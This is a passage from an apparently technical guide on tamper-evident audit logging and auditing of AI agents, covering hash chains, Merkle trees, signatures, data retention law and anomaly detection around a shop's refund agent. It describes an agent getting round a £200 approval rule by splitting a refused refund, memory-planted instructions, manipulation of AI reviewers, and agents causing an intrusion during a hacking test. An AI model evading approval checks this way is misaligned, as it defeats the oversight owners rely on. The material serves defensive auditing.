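*Auditable Agents* ranks the protection of a log on four levels:

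| Level | Protection | Who could still alter the log unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with permission to write to it |
| 1 | Append-only storage | Whoever controls the storage |
| 2 | Hash chain | Anyone who can replace the whole log and recalculate the hashes |
| 3 | Signatures | Whoever holds the signing key and controls the log |

The scale ranks techniques regardless of who operates them. A signed log is at level 3 even if the shop holds the only key and the only copy, and so could rewrite all of it. A level 1 log kept by an outside accountant might be better evidence in a dispute with the shop.

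Each record needs protection from the moment the software writes it. If an organization signs its March log in June, the signature can reveal later changes, but it can't show that nobody edited the log in April.

### A chain of three records

A hash chain calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the previous hash:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

Here, r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two texts end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value such as zero.

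Take the case in which the agent gets round the approval rule by splitting a refused £350 refund into two of £175. With short, invented hashes, the log might look like this:

```
1  issue_refund  order 61774  £350  refused     H(0000 || record 1) = a41c
2  issue_refund  order 61774  £175  succeeded   H(a41c || record 2) = 7be0
3  issue_refund  order 61774  £175  succeeded   H(7be0 || record 3) = c952
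```

An engineer now changes the amount in record 2 to £75. When an auditor recalculates the hash, she gets 19fd instead of 7be0 and knows something has changed. If the engineer replaces 7be0 with 19fd as well, record 3 no longer matches, because its hash depended on 7be0. To hide the change, he would have to recalculate every later hash too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs agents' calls on a separate machine, also numbers each record. Its checking program can then report whether the first fault is a gap in the numbers, a broken link or a changed record.

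Cutting off the end of the log is much easier. If the engineer deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain with consecutive numbers. The log now shows a refused refund of £350 followed by one permitted refund of £175, without the evidence that the agent got round the rule. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for another kind of agent, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short.

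The remedy is to have somebody else keep a checkpoint, which consists of the latest hash and the number of records. The shop could email "3 records, c952" to its outside accountant every evening. If record 3 later disappears, the accountant can see that the log is too short. The accountant can also tell if an engineer changes record 2 and recalculates the hashes that follow, because the final hash will no longer be c952.

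A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when the shop made it. If the shop sends one at midnight, an engineer can delete the record of a 15:20 refund at any time before then. More frequent checkpoints shorten that period but don't eliminate it.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes checkpoints with timestamps from an outside service, and claims that these let an auditor verify the log's completeness as well as its integrity without trusting the operator. This is true only for records that reached the log. Zhao's argument implies that no checkpoint can reveal a refund that the software never recorded.

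### Signatures and receipts

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a record, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Someone who gains access to the log but not the private key can't recalculate a signed chain, because they can't produce the new signatures.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft standard that expired in October, describes how to check a signed record in four steps:

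1. Calculate the hash of the record's contents and compare it with the stored one.
2. Calculate the chain's hash, which also covers the previous hash, the time and the agent's name.
3. Check the signature with the operator's public key.
4. Check that the record's number is one higher than the last.

Each record includes the previous record's hash, so the agent's calls have to enter the chain one at a time, even when several run at once. The draft permits a separate chain for each agent, so agents don't have to wait for each other.

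Emirdag requires the operator to keep the private key in a separate device that signs records without revealing the key. This prevents a thief from copying the key, but a compromised harness could still submit false records for signing. The draft suggests that a gap in the record numbers would expose suppressed records. This works if somebody deletes a record that already has a number. If the harness never submits a record of the refund, the next record takes the next number, leaving no gap.

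A receipt is a signed record of a single action that its holder can check without access to the rest of the log. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, another draft, gives an unusually careful account of what such a receipt proves. The receipt shows that the record carries the issuer's signature and that nobody has altered the action, the principal, the policy or the decision since. It doesn't show that the recorded inputs were true, that the agent did nothing else, or that the action had any real-world effect. The draft forbids implementers to imply otherwise. In the coffee machine example, a valid receipt would be good evidence that the shop recorded a £350 refund, but the customer would still need her bank statement to know whether the money arrived.

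### Merkle trees, transparency logs and witnesses

To check one refund in a simple hash chain, an auditor may have to process thousands of others. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains:

```
               root = H(AB || CD)
              /                  \
     AB = H(A || B)         CD = H(C || D)
       /      \               /      \
      A        B             C        D
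```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of four records. To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the shop supplies C, D and AB, the combined hash of A and B. The auditor combines C with D, combines the result with AB, and checks that the final hash matches the root she already holds. She sees only hashes of the other three records, not their contents. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a tree of about a million records needs 20. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only about 3 KB of proof.

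A transparency log is an append-only log, built on a Merkle tree, that outsiders can check. The operator can prove that a particular record is in the log and that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites.

The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each reader. For example, the shop could show its accountant a log without the second £175 refund and give the payment provider the full version. Both versions would pass every check, and the readers would discover the difference only by comparing roots. *NovaFabric* (2026), which records whole agent sessions, addresses this with witnesses, independent parties who sign each new root before a reader accepts it. This makes it hard for the operator to get signatures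 on two conflicting versions.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a general architecture for such services and became an IETF proposed standard in June. The applications to agents, including those by Emirdag and Toraman, are only individual drafts.

An independent custodian matters more than the choice of technique. In Emirdag's design, an outside custodian with no interest in the agent's behaviour holds the records. The guarantees are void if the operator is also the custodian, and an operator and custodian who collude can invent or suppress records. The draft calls collusion the fundamental limit of any two-party system. A third copy makes tampering easier to detect. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their second log exactly,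 so an operator who had rewritten that log would have been caught.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, from September 2026, combines these techniques and measures what each one adds. It is a prototype that works as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call and records the request, the policy check, any approval, what ran and what changed. It also records where the model's information came from, which code versions were running and who delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning.
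2. It converts the record into a standard sequence of bytes. Otherwise, two programs could write the same refund in slightly different ways and get different hashes.
3. It adds the record to a hash chain.
4. After every 100 records, it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result.
5. It publishes the combined hash on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can easily rewrite.

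The formula for step 4 resembles the one for single records, with M(t) as the Merkle root of batch t:

```
R(t) = H( M(t) || R(t-1) )
```

If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer fits. The blockchain stores only hashes, so the refunds themselves stay private.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. They edited, deleted and reordered records, and created a second version of the log that split off from the original. The table shows how many of the ten changes each setup detected.

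| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting a record | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering records | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Creating a second version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last record, just as it would miss the deletion of record 3 in the shop's log. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the recorder had already closed the last batch and stored its hashes. They wouldn't protect a record in an unfinished batch, and somebody who controlled the whole computer could replace the stored hashes. According to the paper, detecting that a log had been cut short after such an attack requires copies kept elsewhere.

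The full system adds too little delay to be an obstacle, taking a median of 47.6 microseconds per record compared with 20.3 for a plain log. About one record in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and preparing the blockchain entry. A working system could do that work in the background. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, but on 38 events from real coding runs the added delay was smaller, about 14 microseconds.

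The paper estimates that, at assumed prices, publishing the hashes for 100,000 records would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller batches leave records unprotected for less time but cost more, about $23 on the cheaper network with batches of ten. The paper assumes one record per second, so a batch of 100 closes in under two minutes. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a month would need about three days to fill one, so the shop should close batches at fixed times instead.

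The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. According to the paper, a hash chain with append-only storage is enough for internal audits, and a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A public blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in a dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. The researchers didn't test their system against the simpler alternatives.

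The recorder also makes logs easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only the relevant one. This improvement comes from clearly defined fields, which don't require cryptography.

The design explicitly does not aim to record every call. If a refund bypasses the recorder, the hashes will not reveal it. The researchers suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that an outsider could check that recording had stayed on. They leave this to future work, and even then a call could bypass the protected software. The shop can already look for such refunds by comparing its records with the payment service's log.

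## Sensitive data, retention and legal duties

Storage that stops engineers from altering a record also stops the shop from removing data from it, and a full record of tool calls contains a lot that the shop may want to remove. Suppose the customer with the broken coffee machine types her card number, security code and phone number into the chat, and says she needs the money by Friday because she is going into hospital. The harness stores the message because an investigator may need to know what she asked for. The result of lookup_order adds her email address and what she bought. An error message from the payment service might contain a password, and if the harness also logs the agent's instructions, anyone who reads them can learn exactly which refunds don't need approval.

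In the shop's other systems, different people have access to orders, payments and correspondence. The log puts all of it in one place, so a thief has to break into only one system. But the shop can't solve the problem by logging less, because each missing field may make a rule impossible to check. It has four main remedies, each of which limits the auditor in some way.

### Removing secrets before storage

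No audit rule requires a log to contain passwords or card security codes, so the harness can replace them with a marker such as "[card code removed]" before it writes the record and calculates any hashes. If an auditor needs to know which credential the agent used, the record can contain the credential's identifier, which a thief can't use to gain access.

The PCI Security Standards Council forbids most businesses from keeping security codes or PINs after payment authorisation. Its list of places to check includes debugging and error logs, trace files and memory dumps from software crashes. Removing this data from the audit record is therefore not enough if the harness also copies the whole message to a debugging log.

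Finding the secrets is the difficult part. Zscaler's log, for example, redacts arguments by name, so it would miss a card number in a field called "message". Redacting every 16-digit number would catch it, but might also remove a courier's tracking number. Nobody can restore a value that the harness removed by mistake, so redaction is best kept for data that the shop is sure it will never need.

The PCI Security Standards Council also distinguishes masking from truncation. Masking hides digits on the screen, but the full number may remain in storage. Truncation permanently removes the digits, so it is the only one of the two that helps if somebody copies the database.

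### Encrypting single fields

The shop could encrypt the customer's email address and phone number but leave the order number, the amount and the approval readable. A program can then check the £200 rule without the key, and an investigator gets the key only when she has to contact the customer. The key has to be stored separately from the log so that someone who steals the log can't decrypt it.

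Encryption makes the log harder to search. Most methods turn the same address into different text each time, so an investigator can't look up every call that concerned one customer unless the record also contains another identifier. If the shop loses the key, it can no longer read the encrypted data.

If the shop encrypts each customer's fields with a separate key, it can destroy one key to make that customer's details unreadable everywhere, including in backups and append-only storage. The hash chain still verifies because it covers the encrypted text, which hasn't changed.

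### Why a hash doesn't hide a phone number

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so storing a hash in place of a phone number looks safe. The weakness is that anyone can hash a guess. British mobile numbers have 11 digits and begin with 07, which leaves nine unknown digits and at most a billion possible numbers. A thief who has the log can try them all (the hashes here are invented):

```
H(07000000000) = 81fa   no match
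H(07000000001) = 3c07   no match
...
H(07700900123) = e52b   match
```

An ordinary computer can realistically make ten million guesses a second, so this takes at most 100 seconds. The same pass reveals the phone number of every other customer in the log.

Hashing a card number offers little protection if the log also contains part of the number, as logs often do. If a log stores the hash of a 16-digit card number next to its first six and last four digits, only six digits are unknown, so an attacker needs at most a million guesses to recover the rest. The PCI Security Standards Council calls this kind of reconstruction "relatively trivial" and requires extra controls wherever hashed and truncated versions of the same number both exist.

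A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief without the key can't test guesses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. An auditor can still test whether two values are equal. For example, the auditor can check the shop's rule that emails go only to the address on the order by comparing two keyed hashes, without seeing either address. Both systems have to use the same key and write the address in the same way, since a capital letter in only one of them would make the hashes differ and look like a violation.

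The shop should leave amounts readable, because they reveal little about a customer and an auditor can't check a hash, keyed or not, against the £200 limit.

### Keeping the content somewhere else

The design in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* keeps full text, such as tool arguments and transcripts, in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The audit record holds only a pointer to the text and its hash. The shop could restrict the store to investigators and delete each conversation after, say, 90 days. The chain of audit records would stay intact because it never included the conversation. Someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash, so the shop should add a random value to the message before hashing it and delete that value along with the message.

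After the deletion, an auditor can still establish that the agent refunded £350 with approval, but can no longer tell whether a planted instruction in the order's notes led to the refund. Routine deletion could also let somebody destroy evidence, so the shop should record each deletion with the rule that triggered it, and suspend deletion for any conversation in dispute.

Agents that remember things between conversations need longer retention. According to the paper, the harness must keep any conversation that contributed to the agent's memory for as long as that memory lasts, so that people can trace where it came from. If the agent has stored "customer 8812 prefers refunds to replacements", deleting the conversation but keeping the memory would leave the shop with personal data it couldn't explain.

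| Remedy | Suitable data in the shop's log | What it costs an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Passwords, card security codes | She can't recover a value removed by mistake |
| Field encryption | Email addresses, phone numbers | She needs the key, and searching is harder |
| Keyed hash | Identifiers that she only has to match | She can compare values but not read them or test them against a limit |
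| Separate store with a shorter life | Conversations, tool results | After deletion, she may see what the agent did but not why |

### How much storage the records need

Without the content, audit records are small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an illustration with 512 bytes per event:

```
512 bytes x 1,000 events       = 512,000 bytes, about half a megabyte per run
512,000 bytes x 1,000,000 runs = 512 gigabytes, about half a terabyte per day
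```

Keeping a year of records at that rate would take about 187 terabytes, which matters to a large company. The shop's agent makes around 1,000 calls a month, so its records would take up about 6 megabytes a year. In the paper's tests, the average record size ranged from 421 to 711 bytes, depending on the type of event. Actions, which include tool calls, had the largest records, so an organisation that logs mainly tool calls should allow for nearly 50% more storage than these estimates.

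An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen produces screenshots, and the paper estimates that archiving them for a thousand events takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. The harness can't retake them later because the screen will have changed, and a keyed hash can't replace an image that somebody needs to look at. The paper suggests storing only the relevant part of the screen, or only what changed between images, and blacking out personal data first. For these agents, storage cost and privacy are both reasons to delete content early.

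### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but if the shop gave it a tool for deciding which customers may pay in instalments, that could count as credit assessment, and the duties might then apply.

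The legal duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A shop that builds an agent for itself can be both. The European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26* and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text of the Act that marks the latest amendments, give the wording of the three main articles.

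| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period has to suit the system's purpose. A lender whose customers often complain after a year, for example, might have to keep logs longer. Other laws can also change the period, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law. Banks and other financial institutions that have their own duties to keep records keep the logs with those records.

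The provider must also give authorities access to the logs it controls when they make a reasoned request. Where relevant, it must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. It has to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after launch, so an authority investigating an old case might have documentation of how an agent was supposed to work but no remaining logs of what it did.

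None of these duties applies yet. The three articles were due to apply to the listed uses, such as credit assessment, from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed them without changing their wording. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

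Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that launched an agent in November 2027 might therefore never have to follow the logging rules, depending on whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant design change. The amended article doesn't specify whether it does.

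### Minimisation and erasure under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the refund agent if the shop sells to people in the EU, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Britain has its own version with the same basic principles. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs. An organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose (data minimisation), and may keep identifying data only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

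The shop therefore needs a reason to keep each field. Investigating disputed refunds is a good reason to keep the order number and the customer's request, but a poor reason to keep the remark about the hospital, which has extra protection because it concerns her health. Replacing her name with a keyed hash reduces the risk to her, but the hash is still personal data for the shop, which can use its key to identify her.

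Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions cover data that the organisation must process to comply with a legal obligation or needs for a legal claim. If the customer asks for erasure while she and the shop are in dispute over the £350, the shop can probably keep the relevant records until they settle it. A year later it may have no such reason, and the GDPR makes no exception for append-only logs. The shop therefore has to plan for deletion before it writes the first record, either by storing content separately from the log or by encrypting each customer's data with its own key.

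For a high-risk agent, the GDPR and the AI Act are slightly circular on log retention. The GDPR allows a deployer to refuse erasure when the law requires keeping the data, and the AI Act requires keeping logs for six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. A deployer who receives an erasure request in the second month could therefore argue for either keeping or erasing the logs. The safest course is probably to keep the bare record of each call and erase any content that isn't needed to interpret that record.

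### Log retention under PCI DSS

PCI DSS sets the most definite retention period. It requires businesses to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available for analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that break-ins often go unnoticed for a long time, and investigators need older logs to work out when one began. Any card numbers in log files must be unreadable, for example truncated or encrypted.

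The shop could meet these requirements by keeping its audit records for a year, with the last three months in a searchable database and the rest in a slower archive. The shop's PCI assessor can determine whether the separately stored conversations count as part of the audit log. If they do, the 90-day retention period for those conversations is too short.

PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law, so the GDPR's exception for legal obligations probably doesn't cover it. The shop would have to justify keeping logs for 12 months on other grounds, such as its need to detect card fraud. That argument is much easier to make for a record of order numbers and amounts than for a year of customers' messages.

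### Whether "events" means every tool call

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It doesn't list the specific events. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

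Engineers could read the article narrowly. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for developers, proposes logging inference events, meaning each time the model produces an output. For an agent, such a log would include the model's request for a £350 refund, but it might not show that the payment service rejected the request.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log with tool calls, model versions and errors is insufficient where people and high-risk AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the shop, the log might show that staff-17 approved the refund but not that she assumed a colleague had looked at the customer's photo. This would be worth knowing, but recording how staff reach their decisions would mean collecting much more data about them.

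The three purposes seem to support recording every tool call, including those that only read data. Lookups usually matter less than a call that refuses somebody credit, but one that opens a stranger's file can matter too, and the provider can't tell in advance which lookups will. Surapani and colleagues likewise count low-risk reads as tool invocations that need authorisation, although they are describing access control, not interpreting the Act. Recording every call but keeping little of its content would fit both this interpretation and data minimisation.

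The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which could settle the matter. The Digital Omnibus adds no logging rule for agents. Its mention of "Agentic AI" is in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

It is also unclear whose logs the duties cover. Articles 19 and 26 apply to logs that the high-risk system generates automatically and that the provider or deployer controls. That includes the harness's log, but may exclude a gateway's log if the gateway counts as a separate system, and excludes a courier's log, which the shop doesn't control. An organisation could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still lack the independent one that would reveal a missing call, so it should agree retention periods by contract with its payment provider and other suppliers.

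## How the records are audited

Auditing means using records to reach a finding about what an agent did. For the coffee machine refund, an auditor might find that refund-agent paid out £350 at 15:20, that staff-17 had approved the payment just over a minute earlier, and that the refund therefore complied with the £200 rule.

*Auditable Agents* distinguishes this from live blocking, which prevents harm as it happens. The payment service has to accept or refuse a refund within a fraction of a second, using only the data it has at that moment. An auditor works later, so she can't stop the payment, but she has more information. She can read the customer's complaint, check the bank statement and notice that the agent issued another refund an hour afterwards. She can't recreate evidence that no system captured, so she depends on the software that handled the call to have recorded it at the time.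 Her audit should cover that software too. If an engineer switched off the £200 check for an afternoon, an audit could show which refunds went through unchecked.

The shop can audit its agent by checking the records against rules, comparing the permissions it granted with those the agent used, looking for unusual sequences of calls, and reconstructing individual incidents.

### Checking the records against rules

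A program can check the shop's structural policies every night. Suppose the agent issued 240 refunds in March, 14 of them above £200, and sent 200 emails. The results might look like this:

| Rule | Complies | Violates | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund above £200 has prior approval | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| A refund doesn't exceed the order's price | 236 | 0 | 4 |
| An email goes only to the address on the order | 197 | 1 | 2 |

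A result is undecidable when the record lacks a field needed to check the rule, and the shop shouldn't count it as compliance. One of the 14 large refunds broke the approval rule and two are undecidable, so as many as three, or 21%, may have broken it. An engineer should find out why the fields are missing, especially if all the gaps began with the same version of the agent.

Rules that no software enforces deserve the most attention. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of developers' instruction files for agents, where 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. If the shop's limit on refunds is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the nightly check may be the only thing that catches a violation.

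The head of customer service should write the rules, because she knows what she approved, and an engineer can turn them into code. Someone outside both teams, such as the shop's accountant, should read the results. That person can also test the program by adding a few made-up violations to a copy of the log and checking whether the program finds them.

### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

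This comparison needs three lists: what the owner approved, what the account can actually do in the shop's systems, and what the agent did. For March, they might look like this:

| Permission | Approved by the owner | Held by refund-agent | Used in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | 557 calls |
| Issue refunds | Yes | Yes | 240 calls |
| Send emails | Yes | Yes | 200 calls |
| Refund orders more than a year old | Yes | Yes | Never |
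| Change delivery addresses | No | Yes | Never |
| Issue store credit | No | No | 3 attempts, all refused |

Nobody approved the permission to change delivery addresses. An administrator may have given the account a ready-made role that included it. None of the agent's tools uses the permission, but somebody who stole the credentials could. The attempts to issue store credit did no harm, but they suggest that the agent's instructions mention something it isn't allowed to do.

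The unused permission to refund old orders is harder to interpret. If the agent needs it in one call out of 2,000 on average, there is a 61% chance that it won't use it in a month of 1,000 calls. Over a year at the same rate, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A month without use is therefore a reason to ask the owner about the permission, but weak evidence that the agent doesn't need it.

The lists also have to cover the same period. Infosecurity Magazine points out that a least-privilege policy doesn't prove an agent had least privilege at the time of an incident. An auditor who compares March's calls with May's permissions could miss an excessive permission that someone removed in April. She needs a history of changes to the account, which may exist only in the vendor's log if the account is on an outside platform.

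Vendors' logs can have gaps too. OpenAI gives business customers an audit log of administrative events, such as when someone creates, changes or deletes service accounts, keys and projects. In November 2025, a configuration error during a reorganisation of its software caused some of these events to disappear from the log. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries, and a separate fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It found the problem on 19 February 2026, after customers reported it, and fixed it within a few hours.

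OpenAI could reconstruct some of the missing entries from other data, but it could not determine who had made each change. For changes to service accounts and several other types of event, it could recover only the latest update. A customer auditing January's permissions might therefore have been unable to tell who changed an account or what its earlier settings were. OpenAI now monitors for unexpected drops in each type of event, and it advises affected customers to check their own identity and change-management logs. The shop could set up a similar alert for when the log shows no refunds on a normally busy day.

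A vendor's administrative log helps auditors determine what the account was allowed to do, but the shop still needs its own records of tool calls to find out what the agent did. Even a platform log that identifies both the agent and the user, as Google Cloud's can, doesn't contain the shop's approval of a refund.

A systems administrator can draw up the lists, since she can see the account's actual permissions. The head of customer service then has to confirm which permissions she herself approved. If the administrator also assigns the permissions, someone else should occasionally export the list directly from the payment service.

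### Looking for unusual sequences of calls

Each call in a sequence can be acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole. IT Brief New Zealand describes this problem in one of OpenAI's internal tests, where checks on single actions could miss the purpose of a longer series. For the refund agent, an analyst might compare a normal conversation with two unusual ones:

```
normal:   lookup_order -> issue_refund £42 -> send_email
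unusual:  issue_refund £350 (refused) -> issue_refund £175 -> issue_refund £175
unusual:  lookup_order, 40 different orders in one evening, no refunds
```

To find such cases, a program first measures what is typical, such as how many orders the agent looks up per conversation and which call usually follows a refusal. It then flags conversations that differ greatly from this. It has to group the calls by conversation and by customer, because the 40 lookups would otherwise be hard to notice among the hundreds that the agent makes for everyone else.

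Unusual sequences of tool calls are often harmless. For example, if a manufacturer ships a faulty batch of kettles, the agent will suddenly issue dozens of refunds for the same product. A security or fraud analyst should therefore review the results with someone from customer service who knows about the faulty batch.

When the analyst finds a way round a rule, she can usually write a new rule to catch it. The shop could require approval whenever the refunds on one order total more than £200, and the nightly check would then catch the two payments of £175 without any statistics. The search for unusual sequences is most useful for problems that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

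### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's refund agents make 100,000 calls a day for many shops, and ten of those calls are bad. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless calls, the same rate as the Aegis checkpoint in its developers' test.

```
harmless calls           100,000 - 10     =  99,990
false alarms             99,990 x 0.012   =  about 1,200
all alarms               1,200 + 9        =  about 1,209
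share that are genuine   9 / 1,209        =  about 0.7%
```

Reviewers would have to read about 134 alarms to find each bad call. At three minutes per alarm, that is 60 hours of work a day, or full-time work for about eight people. They would soon learn that almost all alarms are false, and might dismiss the nine genuine ones as quickly as the rest.

The detector catches 90% of bad calls and correctly passes 98.8% of harmless ones, which seems good by most standards. Most of its alarms are false because bad calls are so rare. For half of the alarms to be genuine, it could wrongly flag only nine harmless calls a day, or about one in 11,000.

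The 1.2% is also uncertain because it comes from six false alarms in 500 calls. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, so even if the company's calls resembled the ones in the test, it could expect roughly 440 to 2,600 false alarms a day. The shop's agent makes only about 1,000 calls a month. At 1.2%, the same detector would produce about 12 false alarms a month, which one person could easily review.

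Reviewers can save time by grouping alarms of the same kind. Aegis's six false alarms all had the same cause, so correcting one pattern might have eliminated them all. Such a correction needs testing against known attacks, because it could make the detector miss real attacks.

### Sampling and risk tiers

An organisation should record every call, but it doesn't have to give each one the same attention. Suppose a reviewer at the larger company can read 100 calls a day. If she picks them at random from all 100,000, she has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad calls. If she picks them at random from the 1,209 alarms, the chance is about 54%.

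The auditor should also read calls that raised no alarm, because otherwise she would never learn what the detector misses. A random sample of these calls can reveal common mistakes, such as an agent misreading one order in 20, but it is very unlikely to include a one-off bad call. The company is more likely to find such a call through a customer's complaint or by comparing its log with the payment service's.

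Risk tiers direct more of the review to calls that could do more harm. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a higher standard of evidence for agents that can move money, change records or send messages than for one that summarises public documents. The shop can apply the same idea to individual calls:

| Calls | What a program checks | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above £200, and any refund that follows a refusal | Every call | Every call |
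| Other refunds, and emails | Every call | Alarms and a random sample |
| Order lookups | Every call, for whether the order belongs to the customer | Alarms |

If only 2,000 of the larger company's 100,000 calls are refunds, running the detector on those alone would reduce the false alarms to about 24 a day. But the detector would then miss an agent that reads strangers' orders. A simple rule about who owns each order is a better check for lookups, because it should rarely flag a harmless lookup if the log contains the right fields.

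### Models as reviewers

A language model can read far more records than a person can and can compare a refund with what the customer wrote. But measurements so far give little reason to rely on its judgement alone.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Who&When, a collection of logs from failed multi-agent tasks. The best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Models also performed poorly on TRAIL, another collection of logs, in which people had marked the errors. Newer models may well do better, but finding a faulty step in a long log is a different skill from answering questions about the log.

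The best AI reviewer in Dai and colleagues' test caught about half of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. If a reviewer with the same rates read all of the larger company's calls, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day. If it read only the detector's 1,209 alarms, it would pass on about 60 false ones and four or five genuine ones. People would have far less to read, but the company would miss about half of the bad calls the detector had caught. These rates are only a rough guide because they come from coding agents and a different task, but they suggest using an AI reviewer to decide which alarms people read first, not to discard any.

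A reviewing model can also be manipulated, because it reads text from strangers. A customer could write in the chat that a manager has already checked the refund, to influence the review. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends fixed checks wherever possible. Where a model is necessary, it can extract the facts and leave the decision to a rule. For example, the model could extract from a conversation that the customer wanted a refund for one mug, and a rule could compare that with the refund issued for two. The paper also advises keeping the reviewing model's input and output so that an auditor can check the review.

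Models are more clearly useful for sorting and summarising large logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company used models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data, and related signals then revealed the intrusion. Its staff used further models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. These models helped them build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

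Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. An organisation that plans to use a model in an investigation should test it on realistic records beforehand. If the shop ran the model itself, it would also avoid sending customers' conversations to another company.

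### Reconstructing an incident

An investigation usually starts with one known event. Suppose a customer finds that the shop has refunded her for a toaster she wanted to keep. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Find the payout in the payment service's records and match it to the agent's call.
2. Follow the parent identifiers back to the conversation.
3. Read what the model had received before the call, including the customer's messages, the order notes and any summaries.
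4. Establish which versions, permissions and approvals were in force at the time.
5. Search for other calls with the same cause, and list what the records can't establish.

The cause may lie outside the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a web agent that read a manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. If the refund agent had a memory like that, the investigator might have to search weeks of earlier conversations.

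Infosecurity Magazine suggests a practice exercise in which a team picks one agent and one important action from the previous week, then tries to explain the action from existing records alone. The team asks which agent took the action, what permissions it had, why the system allowed it, what the agent had read beforehand, and in what order everything happened. Each question should have a named owner. The shop could try this with its largest refund of the week.

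### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face tested this kind of reconstruction across two companies. Agents running OpenAI's models had caused it during an internal test of their hacking skills, which neither company knew at first. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened or what the records showed |
|---|---|
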